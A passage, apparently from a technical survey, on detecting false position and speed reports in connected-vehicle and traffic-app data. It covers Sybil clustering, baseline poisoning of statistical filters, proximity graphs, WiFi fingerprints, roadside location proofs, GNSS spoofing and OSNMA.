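| What the vehicle sends | Sequence model | XGBoost | Sequence model, values missing | XGBoost, values missing |
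|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed position | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| True position plus a fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random positions | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| True values, sent late | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Late messages were the hardest to detect with complete data. Every value in them was correct when the car measured it, so the values are consistent with one another, as they are in a replayed trip.

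The sequence model was also easy to deceive. Sedar and Kalalas let attackers who sent random speeds fill the gaps in the data with values chosen to look honest. The sequence model missed between 58 and 78 per cent of these attempts, while XGBoost missed at most 35 per cent. The sequence model's overall accuracy stayed near 90 per cent, so the weakness would not have been visible from that figure alone.

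The best-known figures for *CARdea*, 95.35 per cent detection and 0.55 per cent false alarms, average only the four simplest attacks and cover only the messages that the first stage could not decide. When the classifier handled every message, its published detection rates were 91 to 97 per cent for constant values, 68 to 76 per cent for constant offsets, and 60 to 86 per cent for a stealthy attack that stays just within the first stage's thresholds.

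Even those detection rates may be too high. Another classifier tested has a detection rate of 50 per cent, almost no false alarms and an F1 score of 49 per cent. A classifier that never raises an alarm would get those numbers if the team averaged the scores for honest and false messages. In that case, a published detection rate of 60 per cent would mean that the classifier caught only about 20 per cent of the false messages.

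The newest dataset, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), simulates Ingolstadt with normal, cautious and aggressive drivers and 15 types of attack. Training and testing use separate parts of the area, so memorising the streets does not improve a detector's results. The paper reports that the attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 dataset. However, none of the 15 is a slow drift, and a message counts as false only if it deviates by more than a set amount. The first few metres of a drift could therefore count as genuine data.

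A vehicle that detects false messages can ignore the sender, but only a central body can exclude the sender from the network. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) is the current European standard for reporting such detections. Under this service, which ETSI first specified in January 2023, vehicles and roadside stations send their reports to a Misbehaviour Authority. Yoshizawa and Preneel had already criticised ETSI's approach in *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken* (2022). The authority is itself an aggregator, and malicious vehicles could try to poison it with false accusations.

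Detection scores do not measure how much harm the missed messages do. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) points out that earlier test frameworks often measured detection but not how the receiving vehicles moved, and proposes a framework that includes their reactions.

### Shifting the detector's baseline

A detector that learns from recent reports also learns from false ones. André, de Medeiros and Campista examined this in *A Methodology to Assess Data Consistency in Vehicular Networks Using Participatory Sensing*, using a day of bus positions from Seattle. Their filter accepts speeds within three standard deviations of the recent mean. They divided one bus route into three regions, with average speeds of 7, 11 and 17 km/h, and added false reports of 57 km/h.

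When the mean and standard deviation came only from honest reports, the filter caught every false report. When false reports also entered the calculation, and numbered 5 per cent of the honest reports in the busiest hour, the filter already failed in a tenth of the hours in the slowest region. It failed soonest in the fastest region, where 57 km/h was closest to normal. Attackers who alternated between 57 km/h and the average speed shifted the baseline less.

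A short calculation explains the failure. Suppose a share $p$ of all reports give the same false speed and the honest reports all agree. The false speed then lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. At $p=0.1$ this is exactly 3. Once false reports make up a tenth of the data, a three-sigma filter cannot flag them however extreme they are, because they stretch the standard deviation along with the mean. Variation among honest drivers makes it fail even sooner.

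The published curves never fall to zero, even when there are as many false reports as honest ones. A simple recalculation over all reports cannot produce that result, so the study's exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general trend.

A clean filter would reject reports of 57 km/h, so a real attacker would have to raise the reported speeds gradually. Suppose honest speeds average 17 km/h with a standard deviation of 5, which puts the upper limit at 32. If a fifth of all reports give 32 km/h, the next limit is 42. Reports of 42 raise it to 55, and reports of 55 raise it to 73, so the filter accepts 57 km/h after three updates.

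The operator can stop this by replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. With the same fifth of reports false, and the distance scaled to match a standard deviation, the limit rises to about 39 km/h and stays there.

André and colleagues found that the filter could seldom detect a false report of 0 km/h on these streets, because three standard deviations below the mean was usually less than zero. An attacker therefore doesn't need to alter the baseline to fake a jam on a slow street.

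### How many alarms are right

Test datasets contain far more attackers than an operator would expect. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), 30 per cent of the vehicles in VeReMi misbehave. About 40 per cent of the 3.19 million records in *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled version of the 2020 dataset, are false. Researchers need that many examples to train a classifier, but the proportion strongly affects how useful its alarms appear.

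Suppose a service receives a million traces, of which 1,000 are false. A detector catches 99 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It raises 990 correct alarms and 9,990 wrong ones, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of traces is false, $d$ is the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

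$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}.$$

If 30 per cent of traces were false, as in VeReMi, 98 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. For 90 per cent of its flags to be correct when only one trace in a thousand is false, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one honest trace in 9,000.

Requiring a trace to fail a second check can reduce false alarms. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 980 false traces and about 100 honest ones fail both, so 91 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. But checks on one trace are rarely independent. A phone that loses its satellite signal in a tunnel can fail the distance, speed and map checks at once.

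Attackers also tend to concentrate on a few streets. On a street where half the traces are false, 99 per cent of this detector's alarms are correct. 100 traces from honest drivers should produce about one alarm, so twenty alarms from 100 traces on one street point to an attack or to a local cause such as a closed lane or satellite interference.

The server's response to an alarm should depend on these numbers. Leaving 9,990 honest traces out of a traffic average loses 1 per cent of the honest data, whereas banning their owners would remove thousands of users to stop fewer than a thousand attackers. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) tests whether a sender's claimed position fits the strength of its radio signal. It drops a report that fails but leaves the sender's trust score unchanged, because penalties had lowered the scores of honest senders with noisy measurements. Dropping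 reports can still be harmful on a quiet street, where the discarded trace may belong to the only car.

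## Comparing traces with one another

A trace that passes every check on its own can still look suspicious next to other traces. If two devices send the same recorded drive, the copy is easy to spot, because two independent phones almost never report identical coordinates second after second. Adding a few metres of noise turns exact copies into near-copies. Sybil devices may also stay together for a whole trip, as the invented cars in Haifa did, or take up more space than the road has. A single-lane street 200 metres long holds about 27 stationary cars, so 35 separate cars cannot be queuing there.

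The server can also compare totals on neighbouring streets. The number $N$ of reporting devices on a street changes only when devices enter or leave it, or when they start or end a trip there:

$$N(t+\Delta t)=N(t)+\text{entered}-\text{left}+\text{started}-\text{ended}.$$

If a street starts with 10 devices, then 20 enter and 20 leave, but 25 remain, at least 15 trips must have started there. That is normal outside a stadium after a match but odd on a bridge. This test is much less useful where a service deletes the start and end of every trip. A jam should also affect the next street. If traffic on a road appears almost stationary but as many cars as usual keep arriving at the far end, some of the reports are probably false.

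### Measuring similarity

To find near-copies, the server needs a measure of how far apart two traces are. The Fréchet distance is usually explained with a person walking a dog. Each follows one of the two routes from start to finish, at any speed but never backwards, and the distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both finish. For traces made of separate positions $u_1,\dots,u_p$ and $v_1,\dots,v_q$, the server works it out step by step:

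$$c(i,j)=\max\big\{d(u_i,v_j),\ \min[c(i-1,j),\,c(i-1,j-1),\,c(i,j-1)]\big\}.$$

Here $c(i,j)$ is the shortest lead that gets the pair as far as positions $u_i$ and $v_j$, and $c(p,q)$ is the Fréchet distance.

Suppose one car reports positions at 0, 100, 200 and 300 metres along a road. A second car, 4 metres to the side, waits at a red light and reports 0, 100, 100, 100, 200 and 300. Their fourth positions are about 200 metres apart. The Fréchet distance between the traces is only 4 metres, because it allows the first car's single position at 100 metres to be matched with all three of the second car's. But if the second car's position at the 200-metre mark were 150 metres to the side, the distance would rise to 150 metres, however well the rest of the traces agreed.

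Clustering then sorts the traces into groups. DBSCAN, a standard method, needs a radius and a minimum group size. It picks a trace and finds all others within the radius. If there are enough of them, it starts a cluster, adds these neighbours, and then adds the neighbours of every member that has enough of its own. When the cluster stops growing, DBSCAN moves on to the next unvisited trace. Traces left without a cluster are outliers. With a radius of 20 metres and a minimum size of two, traces A and B form a cluster if they are 12 metres apart. A trace C that is 15 metres from B also joins, even if it is 25 metres from A.

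### Sybil vehicles around Dhaka

*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) combines these two tools to find connected cars that use several identities. Each car submits its trace to the trusted roadside units it passes. Each unit checks and signs the part recorded since the previous unit, and a central server later compares the complete trips. A Sybil identity has to contact the same units as the car that runs it, so the two traces should be similar. The invented cars on Waze were not tied to a real vehicle in this way.

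The server treats every trace in a cluster as malicious and every outlier as honest. The minimum cluster size is two, since an attacker has at least one Sybil identity. To set the radius, the server finds each trace's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the point where they start to rise sharply. This method needs no labelled examples. However, distances between honest traces can also rise sharply at some point, and on a day without an attack the server would then accuse the honest pairs whose distances fall below that point. The tests always included attackers, so they do not show how often this would happen.

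Khan and colleagues simulated traffic on a map of a 35 by 25 kilometre area in and around Dhaka, with random routes and starting times. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the vehicles were malicious, and each of these ran one to ten Sybil identities. The detection rate was highest, at 99 per cent, in a sparse setting with 40 vehicles, 20 per cent of them malicious. With 60 vehicles, 10 per cent of them malicious, the rate was 96 per cent, and the method wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest vehicles.

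In the dense setting of 160 to 200 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, the new method detected 94 to 95 per cent and wrongly flagged between 1 and just over 2 per cent of honest vehicles. An earlier method by Baza and colleagues, which makes cars solve computational puzzles, detected 97 to 98 per cent there but wrongly flagged 4 to 5 per cent. The new method missed more because its radius fits the tightest groups, so Sybil vehicles with more spread-out traces fell outside it.

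These conditions favoured detection. If attackers ran five or six Sybil identities on average, the eight malicious cars among 40 added about 44 false identities, leaving honest cars in the minority. With realistic numbers of attackers, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would make most accusations wrong, as with checks on single traces. Cars on random routes also seldom share a journey. If the 200 vehicles in the dense setting covered the whole map, there was only about one for every four square kilometres.

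The comparison took less than 20 seconds for up to 60 vehicles. The earlier method was faster below about 46 vehicles, but for 200 vehicles the new one took about 76 per cent less time. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of traces, from 19,900 for 200 traces to about five billion for 100,000. A city-wide service would therefore have to compare only traces that share a road and a time of day.

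### Vehicles as a graph

Connected cars switch between temporary identifiers, called pseudonyms, to protect drivers' privacy. An attacker can use this to change identity every few seconds, leaving no long trips to compare. In *Sybil-TraceGuard*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat traffic as a graph. Each pseudonym is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if one receives the other's messages or if they are close together.

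A fast clustering step first filters out most normal traffic. A neural network then combines data from each remaining node and its neighbours over several seconds, and sorts the nodes into normal vehicles, Sybil identities and source attackers. Source attackers are the real vehicles that run the Sybil identities. Identifying them matters because an attacker can replace a blocked pseudonym. Possible inputs include how often a node sends messages, how long its identifier has existed and how many pseudonyms report exactly the same position at the same moment.

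| Attack | What the Sybil identities do | Source attackers identified | Honest vehicles misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | form a regular block of cars that looks like a jam | 96.9% | 0.16% |
| Random flood | send random movements at a high rate, with a new pseudonym for each message | 95.5% | 0.07% |
| Copying flood | rapidly rebroadcast neighbours' messages under forged identities | 99.2% | 0.17% |
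| Replay | resend recorded messages later, then switch to random movement | 100% | 0.19% |

On the grid attack, a neural network that did not use the graph identified as many source attackers as the one that did, but it misjudged 18.5 per cent of honest vehicles. When Xu and colleagues removed the module that selects the inputs and builds the graph, the average F1 score for the three classes fell from 99 to 78 per cent on the copying flood, but only from 99 to 93 per cent on the replay.

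The detector was trained on simulated traffic from one road in Luxembourg during ten minutes of a morning. It also worked on other roads and in the afternoon. In those tests, 0.11 and 0.15 per cent of its judgements of honest vehicles were wrong. For the grid attack, each judgement covered about five seconds, so an honest car judged continuously for an hour could expect about one false accusation.

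For the copying flood and the replay, positions and speeds revealed little, and the most useful inputs described how the vehicles communicated. An attacker who sends messages at a normal rate and keeps each identity for a normal time would remove some of these clues. The replay attack keeps to a normal rate, but its switch to random movement probably makes it easier to catch. None of the four attacks uses invented cars that each follow their own believable route. Another possible input is the number of pseudonyms that belong to one longer-lived identifier, but it is unclear how a real receiver would obtain this number, since pseudonyms exist to hide that link.

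### Invented data and camouflage

False mobility data can also distort coverage maps, which show where a crowdsensing service has enough participants. If an empty district looks well covered, the operator may not recruit anyone there. Kocian, Girolami and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Injected Mobility Data on Measuring Data Coverage*, studied a distributed method of building these maps that protects users' mobility data but lets attackers inject false data. In tests with real mobility data, the chance of exposing an attacker depended on the mean of the attacker's statistical profile, presumably because larger contributions stand out more. An anomaly detector that needed no labelled examples filtered out the injected data with high precision. In the technical sense, this means that most of the data it removed was false, but it may still have missed many small contributions.

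An attacker can also hide false data among genuine data. Sammarco, Campista and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Collaboration in Data-Driven Networking*, tested this on records of contacts between wireless devices. Volunteers' computers listen to nearby Wi-Fi traffic and report which pairs of devices exchange data and how much of each exchange the computers overhear. A user might forge a record to make the local network look poor and get better equipment installed. A synthetic forgery contains only invented pairs, whereas a camouflaged one also includes pairs the attacker overheard.

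The server turns each record into a list of numbers, one for each pair of devices, and clustering splits the records into two groups. Detection succeeds if the forged record is alone in its group. Sammarco and colleagues recorded 100 minutes of traffic with eight laptops in each of three places.

| Place | Share of all pairs that an average laptop overheard | Invented pairs needed to expose a synthetic forgery | Invented pairs needed to expose a camouflaged forgery |
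|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side on a table | 79% | the fewest tested (5) | the fewest tested |
| Along a corridor | 37% | about 14 | about 50 |
| Outdoors in a residential area | 18% | about 45 | 36 to 39 |

Camouflage helped the attacker in the corridor but not outdoors. The laptops on the table produced such similar records that any forgery stood out, while honest records outdoors already differed considerably. Forgeries that escaped detection added less than 9 per cent to the number of pairs at the site, which Sammarco and colleagues consider too few to do harm. The F1 score stayed above 0.8 with up to eight colluding forgers among 80 honest records, most of which the team had generated from eight original ones.

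Because this method always makes two groups, it isolates at least one record even when all are honest. When the server repeated the comparison every five minutes, it gave a wrong result for one interval in the corridor because an honest laptop at the far end picked up traffic from outside. In a traffic service, the record of a driver in a quiet suburb could be just as unusual.

### Honest people who travel together

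Honest devices can also produce nearly identical traces. Khan and colleagues did not test convoys or buses, where many devices make the same trip at the same time. If 40 passengers on a bus run a navigation app, their traces agree to within a few metres, and clustering would label all 40 devices as Sybils.

For a speed map, the server can count each cluster of devices that move together as one vehicle, without deciding whether any of them are false. Suppose four cars with one phone each drive along a street at 50 km/h, and a bus with 40 phones on board drives at 20 km/h. The average over all 44 phones is 23 km/h, but counting the bus once gives 44 km/h. If twelve false devices moving together at 5 km/h replace the bus, the same rule raises the average from 16 to 41 km/h. The rule would be wrong for a crowd map, which should count the 40 bus passengers as 40 people.

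A real traffic jam is a harder case because its cars also leave similar traces. In a single-lane queue at 10 km/h with a car every 8 metres, each car passes the same points as the car in front about three seconds later. Merging similar traces could reduce a queue of 20 cars to one, and banning their senders would remove the drivers whose reports are most useful for the map.

Commuters' traces can match by chance. Suppose 200 cars leave a housing estate at about the same time and pass ten junctions, and at each one 70 per cent of drivers go one way and 30 per cent the other. Two drivers make the same choice at one junction with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, and at all ten with probability $0.58^{10}$, or about 0.4 per cent. About 86 of the 19,900 pairs of cars would therefore take identical routes by chance. A match on a rarely used route is much stronger evidence than a match on a popular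 one. If the service can link a phone's trips, comparing several days would also distinguish most commuters from one another.

### Varying the false traces

An attacker who wants to make one street look slow needs several false cars there in the same few minutes, but the cars can arrive and leave by different roads. The Fréchet distance depends on the worst mismatch, so one detour that takes a car 300 metres away from another's route puts the two traces at least 300 metres apart, which is probably enough to keep them out of the same cluster. If the server responds by comparing only the stretches along the target street, the false cars' traces look alike again, but so do those of honest cars in a queue.

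Varying the false traces means the attacker needs more devices. If a false car spends seven minutes on the target street and a total of fourteen on believable driving before and after, the attacker needs three times as many devices to keep the same number of false cars on the street.

### Local checks and central decisions

An edge server receives reports from all participating devices nearby within seconds, so it can quickly find exact copies, cars in a fixed formation or two cars in the same place. But a car at 50 km/h crosses a one-kilometre area in 72 seconds, which is too short to tell a convoy from a group of Sybil devices. A central server can compare whole trips, but only if the edge servers send it more than averages. It can then detect one identity in two distant districts, or the same recorded drive arriving through different edge servers. The live speed map will have changed many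 times before a trip is complete, but the central server can still correct the historical speeds and exclude the devices.

In *Central misbehavior evaluation for VANETs based on mobility data plausibility*, Bißmeyer, Njeukam and colleagues (2012) proposed that vehicles and roadside units check the messages they receive and report to a central server only when something looks wrong. The server's workload then does not depend on the total number of cars. In simulations, three honest witnesses were enough to significantly damage a ghost vehicle's reputation and identify the cause. However, attackers could hide an attack if 37 per cent of the neighbouring vehicles colluded, so an honest majority was not always enough.

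Attackers can also use such reports to accuse honest drivers. If three accusations were enough to exclude a car, one attacker with three Sybil identities could supply them all. *Misbehavior Detection and Attacker Identification in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (Bißmeyer, 2014) requires evidence from a significant number of independent witnesses before the central authority may ask the certificate authorities whether different pseudonyms in related reports belong to the same suspect. The central authority would need to ask the same question about the accusers to be sure that they are independent. The design drew on field tests with real vehicles, and Bißmeyer found that it produced fewer false positives than methods that run only on the vehicles.

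An October 2020 European study, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2*, also considers broadcasting accusations to neighbouring cars. This would warn them sooner, but one false accuser could cause them to distrust an honest car before anyone had compared the evidence. Phones running a traffic app usually cannot act as witnesses because they report only their own positions.

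## Evidence that a device was really there

Phones can confirm one another's presence if the service makes them detect each other by radio. An attacker who is somewhere else can make up a position or a speed, but cannot simply make up a record of such an encounter. Filters that use only the reports fail when an attacker can make two different states of the road look the same. An absent attacker can no longer do this if the server also requires something that only a device on that road could have obtained.

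The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share $h$ of honest devices and a share $b$ of false ones can supply it, and the server drops all the others. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the devices was false before, the share afterwards is

$$\varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon b}{\varepsilon b+(1-\varepsilon)h}.$$

With half of all devices false, $h$ at 90 per cent and $b$ at 5 per cent, the false share falls to about 5 per cent, which can hide a difference of only about 6 percentage points in the share of slow cars. However, $h$ is lowest on quiet roads, where a phone has few other phones or networks around it, so a strict server would discard honest reports where it has the fewest.

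### Encounters between phones

After their experiments on Waze, Wang and colleagues designed a defence that uses encounters between phones. When two phones report positions close to each other, the server sends one of them a random string to broadcast as the name of a WiFi network. The other phone scans for networks and sends the server the name it detects. If the name matches the string, the server stores a collocation edge, an authenticated record that the two devices were once physically near each other.

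The team tested this with two Android phones in separate cars. When the cars were parked with their doors and windows closed, the second phone always detected the name within 80 metres and never at 160 metres. On a highway, at an average of 65 mph and among other traffic, it detected the name 98 per cent of the time within 80 metres and less than 10 per cent of the time beyond 140 metres. A scan took one or two seconds. Bluetooth's range of under 10 metres would be too short for cars.

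Over time the edges form a proximity graph, in which each device is a node and the weight of an edge is the number of times its two devices have met. An attacker can create any number of edges among invented devices, because he controls both ends. To connect the invented devices to real users, he has to take a real phone, called a gateway, out on the road.

The server then spreads trust through the graph from a few trusted nodes, such as WiFi access points in hotels or cafés whose positions it knows. It uses SybilRank, an algorithm from research on social networks, which calculates where short random walks from the trusted nodes would end. At each step, every node passes its trust to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the edges:

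$$T_{i+1}(v)=\sum_u T_i(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_x w_{ux}}.$$

Here $T_i(v)$ is the trust of node $v$ after $i$ steps, and $w_{uv}$ is the number of encounters between $u$ and $v$. After a few steps, the server divides each node's trust by its total number of encounters and ranks the nodes by this score. The walks have to be short because after many steps trust becomes proportional to encounters, and every node gets the same score.

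Suppose a gateway has one edge to each of ten real drivers it has met once, and one edge to each of 1,000 invented cars. At each step, it divides its trust equally among these 1,010 neighbours, so each invented car receives about a thousandth.

Wang and colleagues simulated the graph because they had no public record of enough people's movements to test this on. The graph contained ten trusted nodes and 10,000 real users, a few of whom met others very often and most of whom rarely did. The AUC here measures how reliably Sybil devices ranked below real users.

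| Sybil devices | Gateways | Encounters with real users | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | up to 50,000 | above 0.983 |
| 1,000 | about 500 | up to 50,000 | 0.5 (chance) |
| 3,000 | 500 | 60,000 | 0.75 |

The single-gateway tests favored the attacker, since 50,000 encounters mean that one phone met each real user five times on average. Small groups were somewhat harder to detect, which matters because faking a jam on one street may take only a few cars. When all 1,000 Sybil devices were gateways, more encounters could even lower their rank, probably because the algorithm divides trust by the number of encounters.

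A ranking also needs a cut-off. To calculate error rates, the team marked the lowest tenth of all 11,000 devices, or 1,100, as Sybils. Even with a perfect ranking, this rule would have wrongly marked 100 real users, and on a day without an attack it would wrongly mark 1,000. Newcomers and people who drive at night have few encounters, and a real graph may split into clusters, such as towns whose drivers seldom meet. Wang and colleagues suggest spreading the trusted nodes across these clusters.

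The estimated cost of an attack assumes that 500 gateways require 500 phones, but the server, as described, checks only whether the answer contains the right name. One phone that hears the name could relay it to many invented cars that claim to be at the same spot, and each would get an edge. To prevent this, the server would have to limit how many answers it accepts from one place or check whether each account runs on its own phone.

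Even without relays, the graph limits only the number of Sybil devices. A real phone with hundreds of genuine encounters can still report a speed of 5 km/h while parked in a car. The method also creates a lasting record of who was near whom, tied to permanent accounts, although passers-by learn little because the network names are random and keep changing. It should use little energy, since each phone needs a new encounter only every few months. No traffic service is known to use the method.

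### The radio surroundings of a place

A phone can also show where it is by listing the WiFi networks around it and the signal strength of each. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Trajectory Forgery and Detection in Location-Based Services*, showed why a server might need this evidence. They generated false walking, cycling and driving traces that followed real routes and imitated real movement. More than 92 per cent got past classifiers trained to recognise false movement. Leading commercial services that collect and analyse traces for app developers, including one from the Chinese map company Baidu, accepted every false trace the team sent.

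An attacker who has never visited a street does not know which networks a phone would find there, so a simple comparison exposes the fake trace. An attacker who once made the trip and replays it with the signal strengths recorded at the time is much harder to catch. The defence therefore first rejects any trace that is too close to an earlier one. Repeated real trips along one route always differed by at least 1.2 to 1.5 metres on the team's measure, so the attacker has to shift the old positions by about that much, and the old signal strengths then no longer quite match the new positions.

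To measure the fit, the server looks at what earlier users received within 2.5 metres of the reported position. For each of these reference points $H$, it calculates the share $R_H(s)$ of all readings within 3 metres of $H$ that had exactly the reported strength $s$. Its confidence in the reading is

$$\Phi(s)=\sum_H \theta_1(H)\,\theta_2(H)\,R_H(s),$$

where $\theta_1$ gives more weight to nearby reference points and $\theta_2$ to those with many readings around them. If 4 of 10 earlier readings near a shop were −61 dBm, a report of −61 scores 0.4 before weighting, while a report of −70, which nobody else received there, scores 0. A trained classifier then judges the whole trace from these scores.

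Yang and colleagues recorded 5,000 one-minute traces in each of three busy shopping and residential areas. The false traces were replays with signal strengths changed by at most one unit. The classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time when phones detected at least 7.5 networks on average and the server had at least 0.2 reference points per square metre. For a road 10 metres wide, that is 2,000 points per kilometre. A car at 50 km/h that reports every two seconds leaves 36 points per kilometre, so the server needs about 56 earlier trips. Traffic on a main road provides these within minutes or hours, but on a country lane it may take weeks.

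Where there is little WiFi, a device's location can be checked against the signals of mobile base stations, which should weaken with distance from the mast. In a village near Nanjing, this method was right more than 85 per cent of the time with 0.07 reference points per square metre. Walkers were the hardest to check there because a base station's signal hardly changes over a few steps.

These figures come from tests in which half the traces were false. If the errors fall equally on both kinds, the WiFi check flags up to a tenth of honest traces, far too many to ban anyone on that basis. The team made the false traces for training and testing in the same way, so an attacker who alters the signal strengths differently might do better. The team based the 3-metre radius on 1,000 position readings at one spot and took their average as the true position. This method measures how much the readings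 scatter but would not reveal an error that shifts them all, as happens between tall buildings.

The stored readings are crowdsourced, so on a road with few users, an attacker who reports first can supply the data that the server later uses to check honest drivers. Even if the stored readings are honest, a phone that someone carries along the street passes the check, whatever speed it reports. The check uses little extra data, at most 13 kilobytes a minute instead of 2.25. The greater drawback is privacy, because a list of nearby networks can locate a phone inside a building, where satellite positions are poor. However, the server can store the reference readings without names, which it cannot do with a proximity graph.

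### Signed positions from the roadside

A roadside unit can measure a car's position itself and sign the result. *Vouch* (Boeira, Asplund and Barcellos, 2018) proposes this for connected vehicles, using 5G stations, which already have to track each device to aim their radio beams. The car registers with a certificate and then receives a stream of signed proofs, each containing a position, a time and a measure of accuracy. It attaches the latest proof to its broadcasts, and nearby cars check the signature.

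Between proofs, the receivers predict the car's position from its speed and its highest and lowest possible accelerations, then add a tolerance for measurement error. Hard braking at 8 m/s² changes the position by 16 centimetres in a fifth of a second but by 4 metres in a full second, so more frequent proofs narrow the range of false positions the receivers would accept.

In simulations, an attacker inserted two invented cars into a column of eight connected vehicles while driving right beside the false positions. With five proofs a second and a tolerance of three standard deviations, the check caught every position that was wrong by more than a few metres and rejected at most 5 per cent of honest messages. A simpler check that ignored movement rejected over 70 per cent of honest messages at 100 km/h. Boeira and colleagues argue that a rejected message does no more harm than one lost in transmission.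 A traffic map could work with far fewer proofs, because an error of 3 metres does not matter for that use.

Some earlier location-proof schemes rely on other users as witnesses, which makes collusion easier. A witness can vouch for a friend who is elsewhere, or someone at the place can obtain a proof on an absent person's behalf. Distance bounding counters some of this by timing the reply to a radio challenge. If the reply takes $t$ seconds longer than the device needs to compute it, the device is at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. Relaying the challenge to a distant phone adds delay, and each extra microsecond adds 150 metres to this bound. But a helper at the place who holds the absent person's key can answer in time, unless the protocol makes lending the key risky or impossible.

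The operator of the roadside units learns where every registered car goes. Vouch lets cars use changing pseudonyms, but whoever issues the pseudonyms may be able to link them. In *VeriPlace*, an earlier design that Boeira and colleagues describe, one trusted party handles users' identities, another handles their locations and a third looks for cheating. Its protection against collusion depends on all three. Vouch exists only as a simulated design. It would need accurate roadside units wherever an attacker might want to fake traffic, and as of 2026 no traffic service is publicly known to rely on such proofs of location.

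### Satellite signals that a receiver can check

A phone with an honest user can also send false positions if someone falsifies the signals it relies on. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, showed that this is easy even though phones combine satellite signals with WiFi and mobile networks. Google's location service accepted false satellite signals when they appeared more precise than the network position. When the researchers jammed satellite signals and imitated WiFi networks from another place, phones accepted the new position without warning their users. Falsifying satellite and WiFi signals together shifted a phone's reported position from Europe to Hong Kong.

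Such attacks also poison the databases that phones use to look up the positions of WiFi networks, because these databases consist of users' reports. At Jammertest 2024, an official interference trial in Norway, network-based positions were normally within 200 metres of the true location but mostly 600 to 700 metres off during attacks.

The proposed defence calculates the phone's position many times from different subsets of the available signals, smooths the results using the motion sensors, and then checks them against the position that apps receive. If the attacker cannot suppress every genuine signal, some subsets should still give the right position. On 68 drives at the Norwegian trial, the method detected about 90 per cent of the spoofed intervals at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and it took four seconds on average. Its detection rate was 18 to 24 per cent better than that of existing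 methods in the trial, and up to 58 per cent better in a laboratory test with coordinated attacks. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), a follow-up, reports an improvement of up to 62 per cent.

The calculation runs on the phone in under a second, so it need not reveal anything new to the traffic service. But it protects only people who want to report the truth, since an attacker can switch it off and an invented device never runs it. It is also still at the research stage. According to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, an October 2026 survey by Argo, Nardin and colleagues, Android has no built-in check of whether satellite signals are genuine, and no method tested on phones can both remove false signals and restore a trustworthy position. An app that detects spoofing can at least stop reporting. Argo and colleagues also discuss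 comparing signal strengths from many phones in an area, which could help an aggregator tell regional interference from one dishonest user, but they rate this as the least mature approach.

The satellites can help by signing what they send, as Europe's Galileo system does with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data with a short authentication code, then reveals the key for checking that code about half a minute later, when a forger can no longer use it. Receivers need only public keys. The service became operational on 24 July 2025 (European GNSS Service Centre, *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, 2026). Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports OSNMA. One manufacturer has built OSNMA into a chip for wearables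 and trackers.

OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal but not the signal's time of arrival, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker who records a satellite's genuine signal and replays it a microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 metres further away, and the signature stays valid. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), which describes a simulator for Galileo's next security service, cites several published relay and replay attacks. *Spotr* (Foruhandeh, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) proposed recognising satellites by tiny peculiarities of their transmissions, but a good recording preserves those peculiarities too.

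The next service is meant to authenticate the ranging signal itself by encrypting part of it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that internal tests began in December 2025 and that encryption is planned for nearly the whole constellation by the end of 2026.

For a traffic map, the larger weakness is between the receiver and the server. OSNMA lets the phone verify that its data came from Galileo, but the phone's owner can still change the position before sending it. Forwarding the signed satellite data would not prove where the phone was, because a satellite sends the same data to every receiver in view. The tachograph can provide stronger evidence because it is a dedicated, regulated device. Receiving satellite signals reveals nothing about the receiver, so any loss of privacy comes from what the device then records or reports.

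### Evidence about the phone itself

Device attestation tries to close that gap by showing that a report comes from a real phone with unmodified software. The phone's security hardware creates a key that cannot leave it, and a chain of certificates from the manufacturer or platform confirms this. The server sends a fresh random number, and the phone returns a signed statement that includes it, so an old statement cannot be reused. On Android, Google's Play Integrity service checks whether the device is certified and runs an unmodified system with recent security updates, and whether the app matches the version in Google's store (*I-HITL*, 2026). Apple's App Attest does a similar job.

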